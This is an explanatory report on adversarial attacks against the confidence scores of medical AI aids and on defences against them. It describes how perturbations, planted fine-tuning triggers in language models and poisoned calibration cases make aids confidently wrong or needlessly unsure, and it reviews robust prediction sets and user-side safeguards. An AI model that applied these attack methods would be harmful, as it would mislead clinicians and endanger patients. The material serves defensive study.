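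### Why an attacked model can be confidently wrong

An image classifier's confidence depends only on the raw numbers in its last layer. In the earlier example, 4 for pneumonia, 2 for fluid on the lungs and 1 for a tumour gave 84% confidence in pneumonia. If an attacker alters the scan until the numbers are 1, 2 and 6, the aid reports a tumour with 98% confidence. The calculation does not check whether the scan resembles those the model learned from.

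Some attacks leave a warning sign. If the attacker stops altering the scan as soon as the model's answer changes, the top two answers are almost tied and the model has low confidence in the wrong one. But with slightly larger changes, the attacker can make the model highly confident in the wrong answer.

Measuring calibration on clean scans doesn't show how well calibrated an aid is on altered ones, because the measurement averages over clean scans only. Suppose an aid gives 1,000 clean scans 90% confidence and is right on 900. An attacker then adds 10 altered scans, which the aid gets wrong with 90% confidence. Overall accuracy falls only to 89.1%, so even continuous monitoring would show almost no change, although the aid's confidence on the altered scans is 90 percentage points too high.

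### Changing the confidence and leaving the answer alone

In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) lowered image classifiers' confidence in right answers and raised it in wrong ones. For each image, their program calculates which way to nudge every pixel value to shift the confidence. If the nudge changes the classifier's answer, the program halves the nudge and tries again, up to 15 times.

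Attackers with full knowledge of a model called EfficientNet left its accuracy on ImageNet at 77.67% but changed its confidence so that almost all of the 20% of answers it was most confident about were wrong. They changed pixel values by at most 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a sixth of the common 8/255 limit. Such small changes may not survive in practice, because ordinary image files store values in steps of 1/255 and the smallest changes are lost to rounding. Many hospital scans use finer steps, so they may preserve more of these changes.

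The attack also worked without access to the model, using nudges calculated on ten other models. Galil and El-Yaniv ranked the answers by confidence and averaged the error rate over every cut-off. For EfficientNet, this average rose from 6.9% to 18.5% with nudges of up to 0.005, and to 30.1% with nudges ten times larger. But the attacker has to know which answers are wrong, or have another accurate model to judge by.

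Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, measured how attacks on a model's confidence affect its calibration error. The attacks lowered confidence in every answer, raised it in every answer, or lowered it in right answers and raised it in wrong ones, all without changing the predicted answers. The last four columns give the calibration error in percentage points.

| Model and test images | Accuracy | No attack | Confidence lowered | Confidence raised | Right lowered, wrong raised |
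|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 88.1% | 5.2 | 54.0 | 12.4 | 60.6 |
| Vision Transformer, CIFAR-100 | 93.5% | 6.4 | 57.2 | 4.3 | 61.6 |
| ResNet, everyday objects | 96.6% | 3.5 | 36.1 | 2.8 | 39.7 |
| ResNet, traffic signs | 97.2% | 1.9 | 39.6 | 2.9 | 41.9 |

Raising confidence barely affects the calibration error, and sometimes reduces it, because these models are nearly always right and high confidence matches their accuracy. The attack does its harm when a model is wrong. After it, the first model's average confidence was 99.6%, so users had no way to pick out the 12% of answers that were wrong.

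These attacks are also harder to detect than ordinary ones. On CIFAR-100, a detector based on internal features separated ordinary attacks from clean images with an AUC of 0.998. The AUC fell to 0.90 for attacks that lowered confidence and to 0.78 for attacks that raised it. The decline was smaller for some other combinations of attack and images.

### Attacks on language models' confidence

Attackers can manipulate a language model's confidence during training and during use. In *Uncertainty is Fragile*, Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024) planted a hidden trigger in four models by fine-tuning them on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, half of which contained the trigger. On those questions, the training pushed the probabilities of the options closer to equal while keeping the original answer the most likely. One trigger was the phrase "The answer is" in place of "Answer:".

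The simplest trigger, a short added phrase, raised uncertainty on 97% to 100% of test questions. Zeng and colleagues counted any rise as a success, so these rates do not show how much confidence fell. On medical questions, which were not in the fine-tuning data, the attack still worked on most models but succeeded only 57% of the time on Mistral-7B. Fine-tuning Mistral-7B further on clean questions did not weaken the trigger. Deleting the 20% of the model's weights nearest zero reduced the success rate on the original test from 100% to 77%.

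An attacker who cannot alter the model can still reword the question. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, attacked the confidence that models state in their replies ("B, 80%") by substituting synonyms, adding typos, or appending words to the system's instructions. They report reductions in average confidence of up to 30%, but synonym substitution lowered stated confidence by only 5.8 points when averaged over two older models and several kinds of question. It also changed 22% of the answers that had been right, so it is less able than the attacks on image classifiers to distort confidence without changing the answer.

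Showing a model its own confidence scores gives attackers another way to mislead it. *URAG* (2026), a benchmark for models that look up documents, put each model's scores in its prompt after swapping the highest with a lower one. Accuracy fell and uncertainty rose, though REPLUG, one method of using the documents, was barely affected. Developers should therefore keep confidence scores out of any text that an attacker could edit.

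A hospital can test its own aid with a procedure from *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025). A second language model writes prompts meant to make the aid unsure when it is right and sure when it is wrong. After each attempt, the tester tells the second model how accurate the aid was and how well its confidence scores worked, and the second model tries to improve the prompt.

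### Losing users without causing an error

An attacker can make users stop following the aid without making its answers wrong. Suppose the aid is right on 95 of 100 decisions and a user alone is right 70% of the time. The attacker lowers the aid's confidence in 20 of its right answers, and the user decides those cases alone and gets 14 right. The user's total falls from 95 to 89, but the aid's accuracy is still 95%, so an audit that compares its answers with the final diagnoses would not detect the attack.

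The experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that people would respond this way. Participants followed an underconfident aid less often than an equally accurate calibrated one, and most did not notice the underconfidence.

Lowering confidence is also the easiest of the confidence attacks. The attacker does not need to know which answers are right, since lowering confidence in all of them is enough. It also takes fewer queries than raising confidence. For CIFAR-100 images on which ResNet was about 90% confident, Obadinma and colleagues needed an average of 8.5 queries to lower the confidence by ten points and 36.5 to raise it by ten.

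A defender should therefore track the aid's average confidence as well as its accuracy, separately for each scanner and upload account. This would immediately reveal an attack like the one that lowered all of ResNet's scores, which cut its average confidence from 92% to 47%. An attacker who lowers only a few scores by ten points could easily go unnoticed.

The attack could also have a cry-wolf effect, in which doctors learn to ignore low scores, including genuine warnings.

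### Trying to repair the scores

Temperature scaling does not help, because engineers choose the temperature on cases that have not been attacked. Obadinma and colleagues tested temperature scaling and several other defences against the attack that lowers confidence in right answers and raises it in wrong ones. The table gives results for CIFAR-100.

| Defence | Accuracy | Calibration error before attack | Calibration error after attack |
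|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 5.2 | 60.6 |
| Temperature scaling | 88.0% | 3.4 | 64.3 |
| Adversarial training | 79.0% | 3.5 | 43.1 |
| Best of three hardened models from RobustBench | 62.2% | 19.0 | 20.9 |
| Compression scaling | 88.0% | 5.1 | 21.8 |

The RobustBench model's scores hardly change under attack, but they were already off by 19 points before it, nearly twice the error that Li and colleagues found harmful.

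Obadinma and colleagues designed compression scaling, which moves low confidence scores into a narrow range of high ones. Calibration error can make this method look better than it is, because an accurate model with uniformly high scores will have a low error even though the user learns little about which answers to doubt. If the attack has ranked wrong answers above right ones, raising all the scores keeps that order.

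Averaging several models helps somewhat more, but the damage is still large. In Galil and El-Yaniv's tests where the attacker had no access to the target model, nudges of up to 0.005 raised the average error rate of a single ResNet50 from 7.0% to 43.7%. For an average of five such models, which takes five times the computation, the rate rose from 6.4% to 27.9%, or to 18.2% when the attacker prepared the nudges on models of other designs.

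### Prediction sets that allow for an attack

The usual coverage guarantee for a prediction set fails when an attacker alters the input. According to *Probabilistically robust conformal prediction* (2023), adversarial training does not restore that guarantee.

Gendler and colleagues (2022) proposed a method that allows for alterations up to a chosen size ε:

1. For each possible answer, the program starts with an ordinary score between 0 and 1, such as 1 minus the answer's probability.
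2. It adds random noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of the scan and averages the score over them.
3. It converts the average with the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function, so that 0.5 becomes 0, 0.84 becomes about 1 and 0.98 becomes about 2.
4. It finds the threshold *t* from clean calibration cases in the usual way, then raises it to *t* + ε/σ.

The noise blurs the input, so a small alteration can change the average only a little. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) shows that an alteration of size ε changes the converted score by at most ε/σ. For 90% of clean scans, the right answer's score is no higher than *t*. An attacker can raise that score to *t* + ε/σ at most, so the right answer stays on a list that includes every answer scoring up to that limit.

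The two chest scans from the previous section show how the lists grow. On the first scan, the model gave probabilities of 92% for pneumonia, 5% for fluid, 2% for tumour and 1% for tuberculosis. On the second, it gave 48%, 30%, 17% and 5% in the same order. Suppose averaging over noise leaves these figures and the old threshold of 0.85 unchanged. The 0.85 then converts to 1.04.

| ε/σ | Threshold | Lowest probability listed | First scan | Second scan |
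|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 15% | Pneumonia | Pneumonia, fluid, tumour |
| 0.5 | 1.54 | 6.2% | Pneumonia | Pneumonia, fluid, tumour |
| 1 | 2.04 | 2.1% | Pneumonia, fluid | All four |
| 1.5 | 2.54 | 0.6% | All four | All four |

At a ratio of 1.5, the doctor sees all four answers even for a scan that clearly shows pneumonia. The lists are longer for every scan, attacked or not. More noise would lower the ratio, but it would blur the scan and make the probabilities more alike, which also lengthens the lists.

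The guarantee also covers smaller alterations than readers might expect from the symbol ε, which here means the length of the whole alteration, or the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Changing every colour value of a 224-by-224 picture by 8/255 gives a length of about 12. With noise of 0.5, the ratio of ε to noise would be 24, and every set would contain every answer. These sets can therefore protect only against alterations much fainter than those used to test hardened models.

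### Corrections and more efficient methods

The original guarantee had a gap because it relied on the exact average over all possible noise, which a program can only estimate from a limited number of noisy copies. A corrected version, RSCP+, allows for the estimation error by raising the threshold further and lowering the scores of new cases. According to *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024), the corrected lists often include every answer.

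Later work has tried to shorten the lists while keeping the guarantee. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes two additions to RSCP+, one that transforms the scores after training and one that accounts for the lists during training, and reports that both shorten the lists significantly. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) calculates bounds on how far an attack can move the averaged scores, using a method that doesn't need access to the model's internals.

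A hospital may not want to run its model on hundreds of noisy copies of each scan, so another line of work reduces the computation. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) uses a single noisy copy. The software should draw new noise for every scan and keep it secret, because an attacker could predict fixed noise and break the guarantee.

*Probabilistically robust conformal prediction* produces shorter lists by weakening the guarantee to cover only most alterations drawn at random from a chosen distribution. This guarantee is better suited to random disturbances, such as dust on a lens, than to an attacker, who will look for the rare alterations it doesn't cover.

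For records, unlike images, there may be a way to avoid the trade-off. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026), which concerns software that detects break-ins from network traffic, calculates the score only from features that the attacker's changes do not affect. An attack therefore cannot change the score, and the threshold needs no widening. A hospital aid could similarly base its lists on laboratory results that come straight from the analyser, though the lists would still be long if those results did little to narrow the diagnosis.

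### Poisoned calibration cases

All these methods assume that no one has tampered with the calibration cases. An attacker who can relabel them can move the threshold without altering a patient's scan. The attacker can lower a case's score by relabelling it with the answer the model assigns the highest probability, or raise it by using an answer the model assigns almost no probability.

Suppose a hospital has 999 calibration cases and wants 90% coverage, so the threshold is the 900th-lowest score. If an attacker gives the 50 highest-scoring cases very low scores, the threshold drops to what was the 850th-lowest score, and coverage falls to about 85%. If the attacker instead gives 100 low-scoring cases the highest possible score, the threshold reaches the maximum and every list contains every answer.

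The hospital can protect coverage by using the 950th-lowest score instead. The lists will then contain the right answer at least 90% of the time even if an attacker has changed any 50 cases. But the lists will be longer when nobody has tampered with the cases, and an attacker now needs to change only 50 cases to make the lists useless, half as many as before.

Splitting the data gives a different kind of protection. The 2025 overview describes a method by Scholten and Günnemann that trains several models on separate parts of the data and combines their predictions, with a guarantee against both poisoned training data and altered inputs. Each poisoned example can affect only one part, so if there are 10 models, 3 poisoned examples can corrupt at most 3 of them. The same idea can protect calibration cases, but each model learns from less data. It is cheaper for a hospital to keep a signed copy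 of the calibration cases and record who changes them.

### When to give no recommendation

A list that names most of the possible answers will probably include the right one, but it doesn't help the user choose. If a list contains the right answer 95% of the time and the user alone is right 70% of the time, the list improves decisions only if the user picks the right answer in more than 74% of the cases where the list includes it. A list that rules out only answers the user had already dismissed will not meet that threshold. In such cases, the aid should abstain and say plainly that it has no recommendation.

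The decision to abstain must not depend on a score that the attacker can change. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) describes attacks that change this score so that right answers are withheld and wrong ones are shown. Galil and El-Yaniv tried such an attack on SelectiveNet, a model trained to abstain on difficult images. One version answered 65% of CIFAR-10 images, and 0.12% of those answers were wrong. Under attack, it answered the same share of images, but 8.0% of its answers were wrong, and these included nearly all of the model's mistakes. Its error rate over all the images was only 5.2%, so users would have seen a smaller share of wrong answers if it had never abstained.

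A robust set is a sounder basis for deciding when to show a recommendation. The software can calculate the set without displaying it, show a recommendation if the set contains one answer, and abstain otherwise. But the guarantee that 90% of sets contain the correct answer is an average over all cases, so if half the sets contain one answer, up to 20% of those answers could be wrong. With 99% coverage, that limit falls to 2%, but the aid will abstain more often.

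Robust prediction sets keep the right answer in the set but do not stop an attacker from adding wrong ones. An attacker can therefore add wrong answers to make the aid abstain, much as an attacker can provoke false alarms. These abstentions can drive users to work without the aid. When abstentions rise, the software should fetch the original scans and run the aid again.

Researchers usually judge robust sets by their coverage and average length, as *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) describes. Neither measures whether users make better decisions. Cresswell and colleagues ran human trials, but with ordinary sets and unaltered inputs. Their results probably overstate how much robust sets would help, because widening the threshold makes single-answer sets, which helped people most, rarer.

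## Helping users judge each recommendation

If an attacker alters an answer and its confidence score without setting off an alert, only the user can catch the error. Designers can help by changing when users see the advice, giving them something to compare it with, or prompting them to think harder about it.

Nobody attacked the aid in the experiments below. It made ordinary mistakes or ones the researchers had scripted. In the two experiments that came closest to an attack, the aid's accuracy fell sharply partway through. Most participants were online workers.

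### Two rates for good and bad reliance

A user who follows 80% of an aid's recommendations could be following good advice or bad. To find out which, researchers ask for an answer before and after showing the advice, as in the bird experiment. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) counts only the cases where the first answer differs from the advice. Two rates, which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) credits to Schemmer and colleagues, describe these cases:

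- adoption rate = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers followed by right advice
- resistance rate = right first answers kept against wrong advice / all right first answers followed by wrong advice

Researchers usually call them relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance.

Take the earlier example of 100 decisions, now with yes-or-no answers. The user alone gets 70 right, and the aid gets 90 right after an attacker spoils 5 of its answers. If the user and the aid err independently, the results might be:

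| First answer | Advice | Cases | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 63 | 63 |
| Wrong | Right | 27 | 18 |
| Right | Wrong | 7 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3 | 0 |

The adoption rate is 18/27, or 67%, and the resistance rate is 4/7, or 57%. A plain count would put overreliance at 6 of the 10 wrong recommendations, because it includes the 3 cases where the user had already made the same mistake.

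A low resistance rate helps an attacker who wants users to accept wrong answers, and a low adoption rate helps one who wants them to abandon the aid. A defence can easily raise one rate while lowering the other. If a warning leads this user to resist wrong advice in 6 of the 7 cases but adopt right advice in only 14 of the 27, the user's right decisions fall from 85 to 83.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) also divides the adoption rate by the share of right first answers that users gave up for wrong advice. Here the ratio is 67% divided by 43%, or about 1.6. A ratio of 1 means the user switches to right and wrong advice equally often. The ratio can mislead on its own, because someone who adopts 2% of right advice and 1% of wrong advice has a ratio of 2 but hardly uses the aid.

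Plain measures of overreliance remain more common. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) counted 13 studies that used them, compared with 10 that used the adoption rate and 9 that used the resistance rate. Asking people for their own answer first can change how they use the advice, which is one reason to prefer the plain measures.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Asking for a first answer is one form of cognitive forcing, which means interrupting a quick judgement so that the user thinks about the case. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three forms on 199 online workers. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a substitute. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

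In the forcing designs, participants decided first and could then revise their answer, clicked a button to see the advice, or waited 30 seconds for it. In two ordinary designs, they saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Each participant tried two designs and answered 12 scored questions in each.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
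| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Rated complexity of the system (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

When the AI gave wrong advice about a meal, forcing helped people resist it, but they still did much worse than people with no AI. Forcing did not significantly change overall accuracy. The averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right.

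If those figures held for an aid that is right 95% of the time, forcing would lead users to make about 4 fewer right decisions in every 100. It would improve decisions only if the aid were right less than about 79% of the time. This threshold is rough, because the overall difference it depends on could be due to chance. Still, forcing seems more useful during a heavy attack than in normal operation, and the defender may not know whether such an attack is happening.

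Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, but not significantly lower for trust or preference, although the abstract describes them as the least popular. A 30-second wait per scan would add 50 minutes to a day of 100 scans. Forcing helped more among people who enjoy effortful thinking, at least when they had to find the best substitute as well as the right ingredient.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment is not evidence that deciding first works better than waiting. A practical advantage of deciding first is that the software can record users' first answers and calculate both rates from them. However, users who catch more errors may also trust the aid less, which would help an attacker who wants them to abandon it.

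### Asking first only where the user is likely to be right

Instead of slowing every decision, the software can ask for a first answer only when the user is likely to do better than the aid. *Who Should I Trust* tested this with a task in which people predicted strangers' incomes. To estimate a person's chance of being right on a new case, the program finds 10 similar past cases and uses the person's decision rules to predict how they would have answered each. It then averages the results, giving less weight to cases that are less similar:

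chance of being right = average of [*w* × (1 if the predicted answer is right, 0 if wrong) + (1 − *w*) × 0.5]

The weight *w* is 2 / (2 + *d*), where *d* is the distance between the past case and the new one. If all 10 past cases are at a distance of 2, *w* is 0.5 for each, and a person who would have got 8 of them right has an estimated 65% chance of being right on the new case. In a test with 30 people, the estimates correlated moderately with actual accuracy (r = 0.48).

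The main experiment had 289 valid participants in five groups. They decided 20 cases alone, corrected the rules the program had inferred, and then decided 20 more. The aid was right 70% of the time.

| What participants saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No aid | 72.1% |
| Advice with the aid's confidence | 72.0% |
| Advice with both chances of being right | 75.8% |
| Advice only after a first answer, when the person was likelier to be right | 76.7% |
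| An explanation without the advice, when the person was likelier to be right | 75.4% |

Only asking first differed significantly from showing the aid's confidence alone (p = 0.027), though the other two designs fell just short of significance (p = 0.078 for each). Asking first also reduced agreement with wrong advice without significantly reducing agreement with right advice. Participants found the system more complex when it asked first or showed both chances, and about a quarter of those who saw both chances ignored them.

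These results are better than with blanket forcing, but the aid was no more accurate than its users. With a much better aid, the program would rarely find cases where the user was more likely to be right than the aid.

The comparison also uses the aid's confidence score, which an attacker can change. Raising the score makes the aid look better than the user on almost every case, and lowering it makes good advice look unreliable. The design that asked first beat the confidence display on cases where the aid was confident but wrong (p = 0.022), so taking the user's abilities into account can limit the harm from a bad score. A safer version would replace the live score with the aid's past accuracy on confirmed cases of the same type, because an altered scan cannot change that record.

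### Prompts when users rely on the aid too much

Software can also monitor how people use the aid and interrupt only when they rely on it too much or too little for how reliable it is. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, define over-trust as relying on the aid because the user thinks it performs better than they do, when it performs worse. The software cannot observe what the user believes, so it infers that belief from the user's choice to rely on the aid.

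In one experiment, people flew a simulated drone over a road and chose at each checkpoint whether to look for potholes themselves or let the drone do it. The drone was right 90% of the time until a storm began after the sixth checkpoint, and 50% of the time after that. An indicator always showed the drone's current reliability. If a participant chose the drone during the storm and had also chosen it at one of the previous two checkpoints, the software gave a prompt. Depending on the group, the prompt was a warning sign, a falling tone, a cartoon drone, or the words "This choice might not be a good idea."

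The researchers measured performance partly with d′, from signal detection theory. It shows how well people tell potholes from clear road, separately from any general tendency to report potholes:

d′ = z(share of potholes reported) − z(share of clear roads reported as potholes)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Someone who says "pothole" for 84% of potholes and 16% of clear roads has a d′ of 2. So does someone who says it for 93% and 31%, who is equally able to tell the two apart but readier to say "pothole". A d′ of 0 means no ability to tell potholes from clear roads.

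| During the storm | No prompt | Written prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints inspected by the participant | 22% | 63% |
| d′ | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 72% |

The written prompt significantly increased manual inspections and d′, but accuracy did not differ significantly among the five groups. The other prompts had smaller effects. People without a prompt kept using the drone even though the indicator showed it had become unreliable. The analysis covers 116 of 194 participants, because the others steered the drone off course and did not finish in time. The researchers expected a manual inspection to take 15 seconds and an automatic one 10, so following the prompt also took more time.

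Okamura and Yamada designed the method to detect people who rely on an aid too little or too much, but this experiment tested it only against over-trust. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* describes another system, Pred-RC, which predicts whether showing a person the machine's confidence would change their reliance, then decides whether to show it.

All such prompts depend on an accurate measure of the aid's reliability, and an undetected attack makes the old measure wrong. If the software still rates the aid as right 95% of the time, it will not warn users who accept corrupted answers. A system that also prompts against underreliance could do more harm, by encouraging users who had noticed the errors to rely on the aid again.

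The defender can reduce this risk by regularly checking the aid's recent answers against confirmed outcomes. Suppose the software checks 20 random cases and flags the aid as unreliable if 4 or more are wrong. An aid that is still right 95% of the time will be wrongly flagged in 1.6% of checks. If an attack has lowered its accuracy to 60%, about 98% of checks will flag it. But if the attacker has spoiled only 5 answers in 100, lowering accuracy to 90%, only about 13% will. The method is therefore best suited to detecting heavy attacks on decisions whose outcomes are known quickly.

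### Second opinions

A doctor who is unsure about an aid's answer might ask a colleague. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) tested such second opinions in three experiments where people judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. Each participant read 20 reviews with an AI that was right on 15 of them.

In the first experiment, with 428 people, three of the four groups always saw another worker's opinion as well as the AI's. These opinions agreed with the AI on 77%, 51% or 30% of reviews, depending on the group. All three groups accepted fewer wrong recommendations but also rejected more right ones, and overall accuracy did not change significantly. Participants took longer when the opinions often disagreed with the AI.

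The second experiment, with 516 people, produced similar results whether the researchers attributed the second opinion to a person or to another AI. In two of the four groups with second opinions, accuracy was significantly lower than with the AI alone.

When a second opinion disagreed with the AI, people relied less on the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Surprisingly, agreement did not make them rely on it more. In the first experiment, agreement even reduced their reliance on wrong advice, so the second opinion seems to have made people more sceptical in general.

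Poor advice may explain much of this. A worker who agreed with the AI on only 30% of these reviews could have been right on at most 55% of them, little better than chance. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about the value of a skilled colleague.

The third experiment had 336 participants, and two of its three groups could request an opinion. Across all participants, the pattern was much the same, but decisions no longer took extra time. Among those who asked at least once, overreliance fell and underreliance did not rise, but only when the opinions usually agreed with the AI. That comparison is weaker evidence because people who ask for help may differ from those who do not.

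A more promising arrangement for a hospital is to have a colleague decide only the cases where the doctor and the aid disagree, which are 34 of the 100 decisions in the example. A colleague who gets 90% of them right would raise the number of correct decisions from 85 to about 94. The colleague would have to be right on about four in five of the disputed cases to do better than always following the aid, which gets 90 of the 100 decisions right. The disputed cases may be unusually hard, so the hospital should measure how accurate colleagues are on them.

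A colleague giving a second opinion should work without seeing the user's answer or the aid's and, if an image is suspicious, should use the original file. A second AI is a weaker check, because an alteration that causes errors in one model often causes errors in another. An attacker who controls the second AI can also make it contradict the aid's good advice, and experiments suggest that users would then rely on the aid less.

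### Warnings that the aid can be wrong

A general warning is much easier to provide than a second reader. *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) tested whether telling people to be sceptical improves their decisions. The 131 participants either sorted geometric shapes into two types or judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated. Each worked alone in one session and with a simulated AI's advice in another. In the laboratory version, the sessions were at least a day apart.

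The advice was right about 90% of the time for 72 decisions. Its accuracy then fell to about 75%, 60% and 45% over three blocks of 24 decisions, before returning to 90% for the last 72. Before the session with advice, the researchers told all participants that the AI was good but could make errors. They also told one group that human intuition was a useful guide to errors, and asked its members to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

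Peters and Scharlau measured the effect of advice as the difference between each person's d′ with and without it, separately for right and wrong advice. They used a Bayesian model to account for the greater uncertainty about wrong advice, which was about a quarter as common as right advice. The last two rows of the table are derived from the paper's counts of how often participants switched to the AI's answer.

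| | Neutral instruction | Told to be sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Change in d′, all advice | +0.89 | +0.85 |
| Change in d′, right advice | +1.5 | +1.4 |
| Change in d′, wrong advice | −0.68 | −0.64 |
| Adoption rate | 74.0% | 74.4% |
| Resistance rate | 65.2% | 65.7% |

The sceptical group gained slightly less from right advice, and the 95% interval for that difference excluded zero. They were not clearly better protected against wrong advice. Because the overall difference is tiny and the two rates are almost identical, it is fairer to conclude that the instruction did not help than to accept the abstract's conclusion that it worsened performance. The rates are approximate, because the first answers came from an earlier session and some people would have changed their minds without any advice.

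Participants noticed when the advice got worse, and by the end of the bad phase their trust had fallen and their distrust had risen, although the first drop, to 75%, had no clear effect. (The abstract reverses the direction of these changes, but both the results and a summary by TRR 318, the research centre behind the study, show that trust fell.) When the AI improved, d′ returned to its earlier level of about 2.0 and participants reported using the advice as much as before, but their trust did not recover in the remaining 72 decisions. A defender who looked only at trust ratings would therefore have overestimated the lasting damage to people's use of the AI.

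Other warnings have worked better. Peters and Scharlau cite an experiment in which a disclaimer reduced overreliance, perhaps because it stayed on the screen throughout. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, people classified patterns of dark and light cells, and a simulated AI gave wrong advice on one kind of pattern. In one experiment, warned participants misclassified 32% of those patterns in the first phase and 15% in the second, compared with 35% and 24% for participants who were not warned. People without the AI misclassified 4% and 6%, so the warning removed only part of the harm.

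Like the randomly assigned hedges described earlier, a warning that applies to every answer gives users no way to tell which ones to doubt.

### Explanations that users can check

An aid can usually explain its wrong answers as well as its right ones, so explanations may not help users tell them apart, even though each explanation, unlike a general warning, concerns a particular answer. Suppose 80% of explanations are convincing, for right and wrong answers alike. A user who used to follow half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones now follows all the answers with convincing explanations and no others. Agreement rises by 30 percentage points for both right and wrong answers, so the user follows the aid more without becoming any better at judging it.

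Buçinca and colleagues add that people seldom study each explanation, and may take its mere presence as a sign that the AI is competent. *Explain To Decide* (2023) describes an experiment in which explanations affected the adoption rate but had no significant effect on the resistance rate. Lu and colleagues' paper on second opinions cites a meta-analysis in which people decided about equally well with and without explanations. It also mentions an exception, in which people assessed offenders' risk of reoffending more accurately when explanations showed which features had influenced an AI.

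An explanation can help users verify an answer if it makes checking the answer easier than solving the problem, and if a wrong answer would fail the check. For a drug dose, the aid could show the patient's weight, the dose per kilogram and the calculation. A doctor can compare the weight with the chart and redo the multiplication in seconds. An aid that reports a fracture can mark its position so the doctor knows where to look. By contrast, a doctor who learns that age and blood pressure raised a patient's risk score still cannot tell whether the score is right.

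Even an easy check helps only if people do it. In the meal experiment, the explanation listed the ingredients the AI recognised. The AI's errors all came from overlooking the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, so people could have caught them by comparing the list with the picture. Yet people who saw the advice at once found the right ingredient on only 8% of the meals the AI got wrong. The forcing designs raised this to 27%, which suggests combining checkable explanations with a reason to check them. But every forcing design included the explanation, so the experiment does not show how much the explanation contributed.

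When an aid is under attack, its user also needs evidence that is free from the attacker's changes. If the aid's explanation for a drug dose gives a false weight for the patient, a clinician can catch the error by checking the dose against the weight in the patient's chart, unless the attacker has put the false weight there too. The aid should therefore link each checkable fact to its original source, such as the reading from the scales.

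### How caution affects each kind of attack

The example of 100 decisions shows when greater caution helps. The ordinary user below has the rates from the first table. The cautious user resists 86% of wrong advice but adopts only 52% of right advice, as users did after the warning. The user who checks also resists 86% of wrong advice but adopts 67% of right advice.

| Right answers spoiled | Aid's accuracy | Ordinary user | Cautious user | User who checks |
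|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 87.5 | 84.3 | 88.5 |
| 5 | 90% | 85.0 | 83.0 | 87.0 |
| 40 | 55% | 67.5 | 74.1 | 76.5 |

Caution protects users from an attacker who corrupts 40 answers and wants users to accept them. Another attacker might cause a few obvious errors and then stop, aiming to make users distrust the aid. If users stay cautious after the aid is sound again, they help that attack succeed and will get about 3 fewer decisions right in every 100.

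Some evidence suggests that such caution can last. In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, Malamas and Koutras (2026) had people sort simulated security alerts with an AI's help. Those who received misleading advice early tended to keep checking and overruling the AI after it improved. The results include no significance tests, so they show that this can happen but not how often.

This is a reason not to put a permanent general warning on the hospital's imaging aid or force doctors to slow down on every scan. A better choice is to ask doctors for their own answer before they see the aid's when the stakes are high, as with faint lung nodules, and to send any disagreement between the two to a colleague. The colleague can correct the doctor's errors as well as the aid's, so the arrangement does not depend on making the doctor more sceptical, though nobody has tested it against an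 attack.

First answers could also reveal attacks on easy cases. If doctors and the aid are each right on 98% of obvious fractures, they should disagree on at most 4%. A sudden rise to 15% would be a reason to investigate, even if no detector had flagged a scan. Asking for first answers on a random sample of easy cases would be enough to monitor the disagreement rate without slowing doctors down on the rest.

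## Restoring justified reliance after an attack

When an investigation confirms an attack, the defender has to repair the aid before users return to it, because until then they would be following bad advice. The defender then has to bring those users back so that they don't lose the help of an aid that works properly again.

Nobody seems to have tested a full recovery with people who had used an attacked decision aid. Most of the evidence below comes from short experiments in which researchers scripted the errors. The experiments that involved an attack were about self-driving cars.

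### The order of work

1. Contain the attack. The software stops showing any recommendation the attacker could have affected, and security staff copy the logs and close the route the attacker used.
2. Identify the decisions the attack affected, and review them.
3. Repair the aid by removing the cause.
4. Re-test the repaired aid without users.
5. Tell users what happened, what has changed and how the aid did in the re-test.
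6. Watch how users' reliance returns, and step in if it goes too far or not far enough.

To identify the affected decisions, staff need the earliest date the attacker could have got in. They run the original inputs from that date onward through a clean copy of the aid and compare its answers with those the doctors saw. Suppose the aid gave 1,000 recommendations in that period, the clean copy disagrees with 40, and doctors followed 30 of the 40. Staff review those 30 patients' cases first, starting with patients whose treatment can still change. The review should also cover sound recommendations that doctors rejected after the first visible error.

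This comparison depends on accurate records. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) recommend tamper-proof logs that keep an AI's outputs in their original order.

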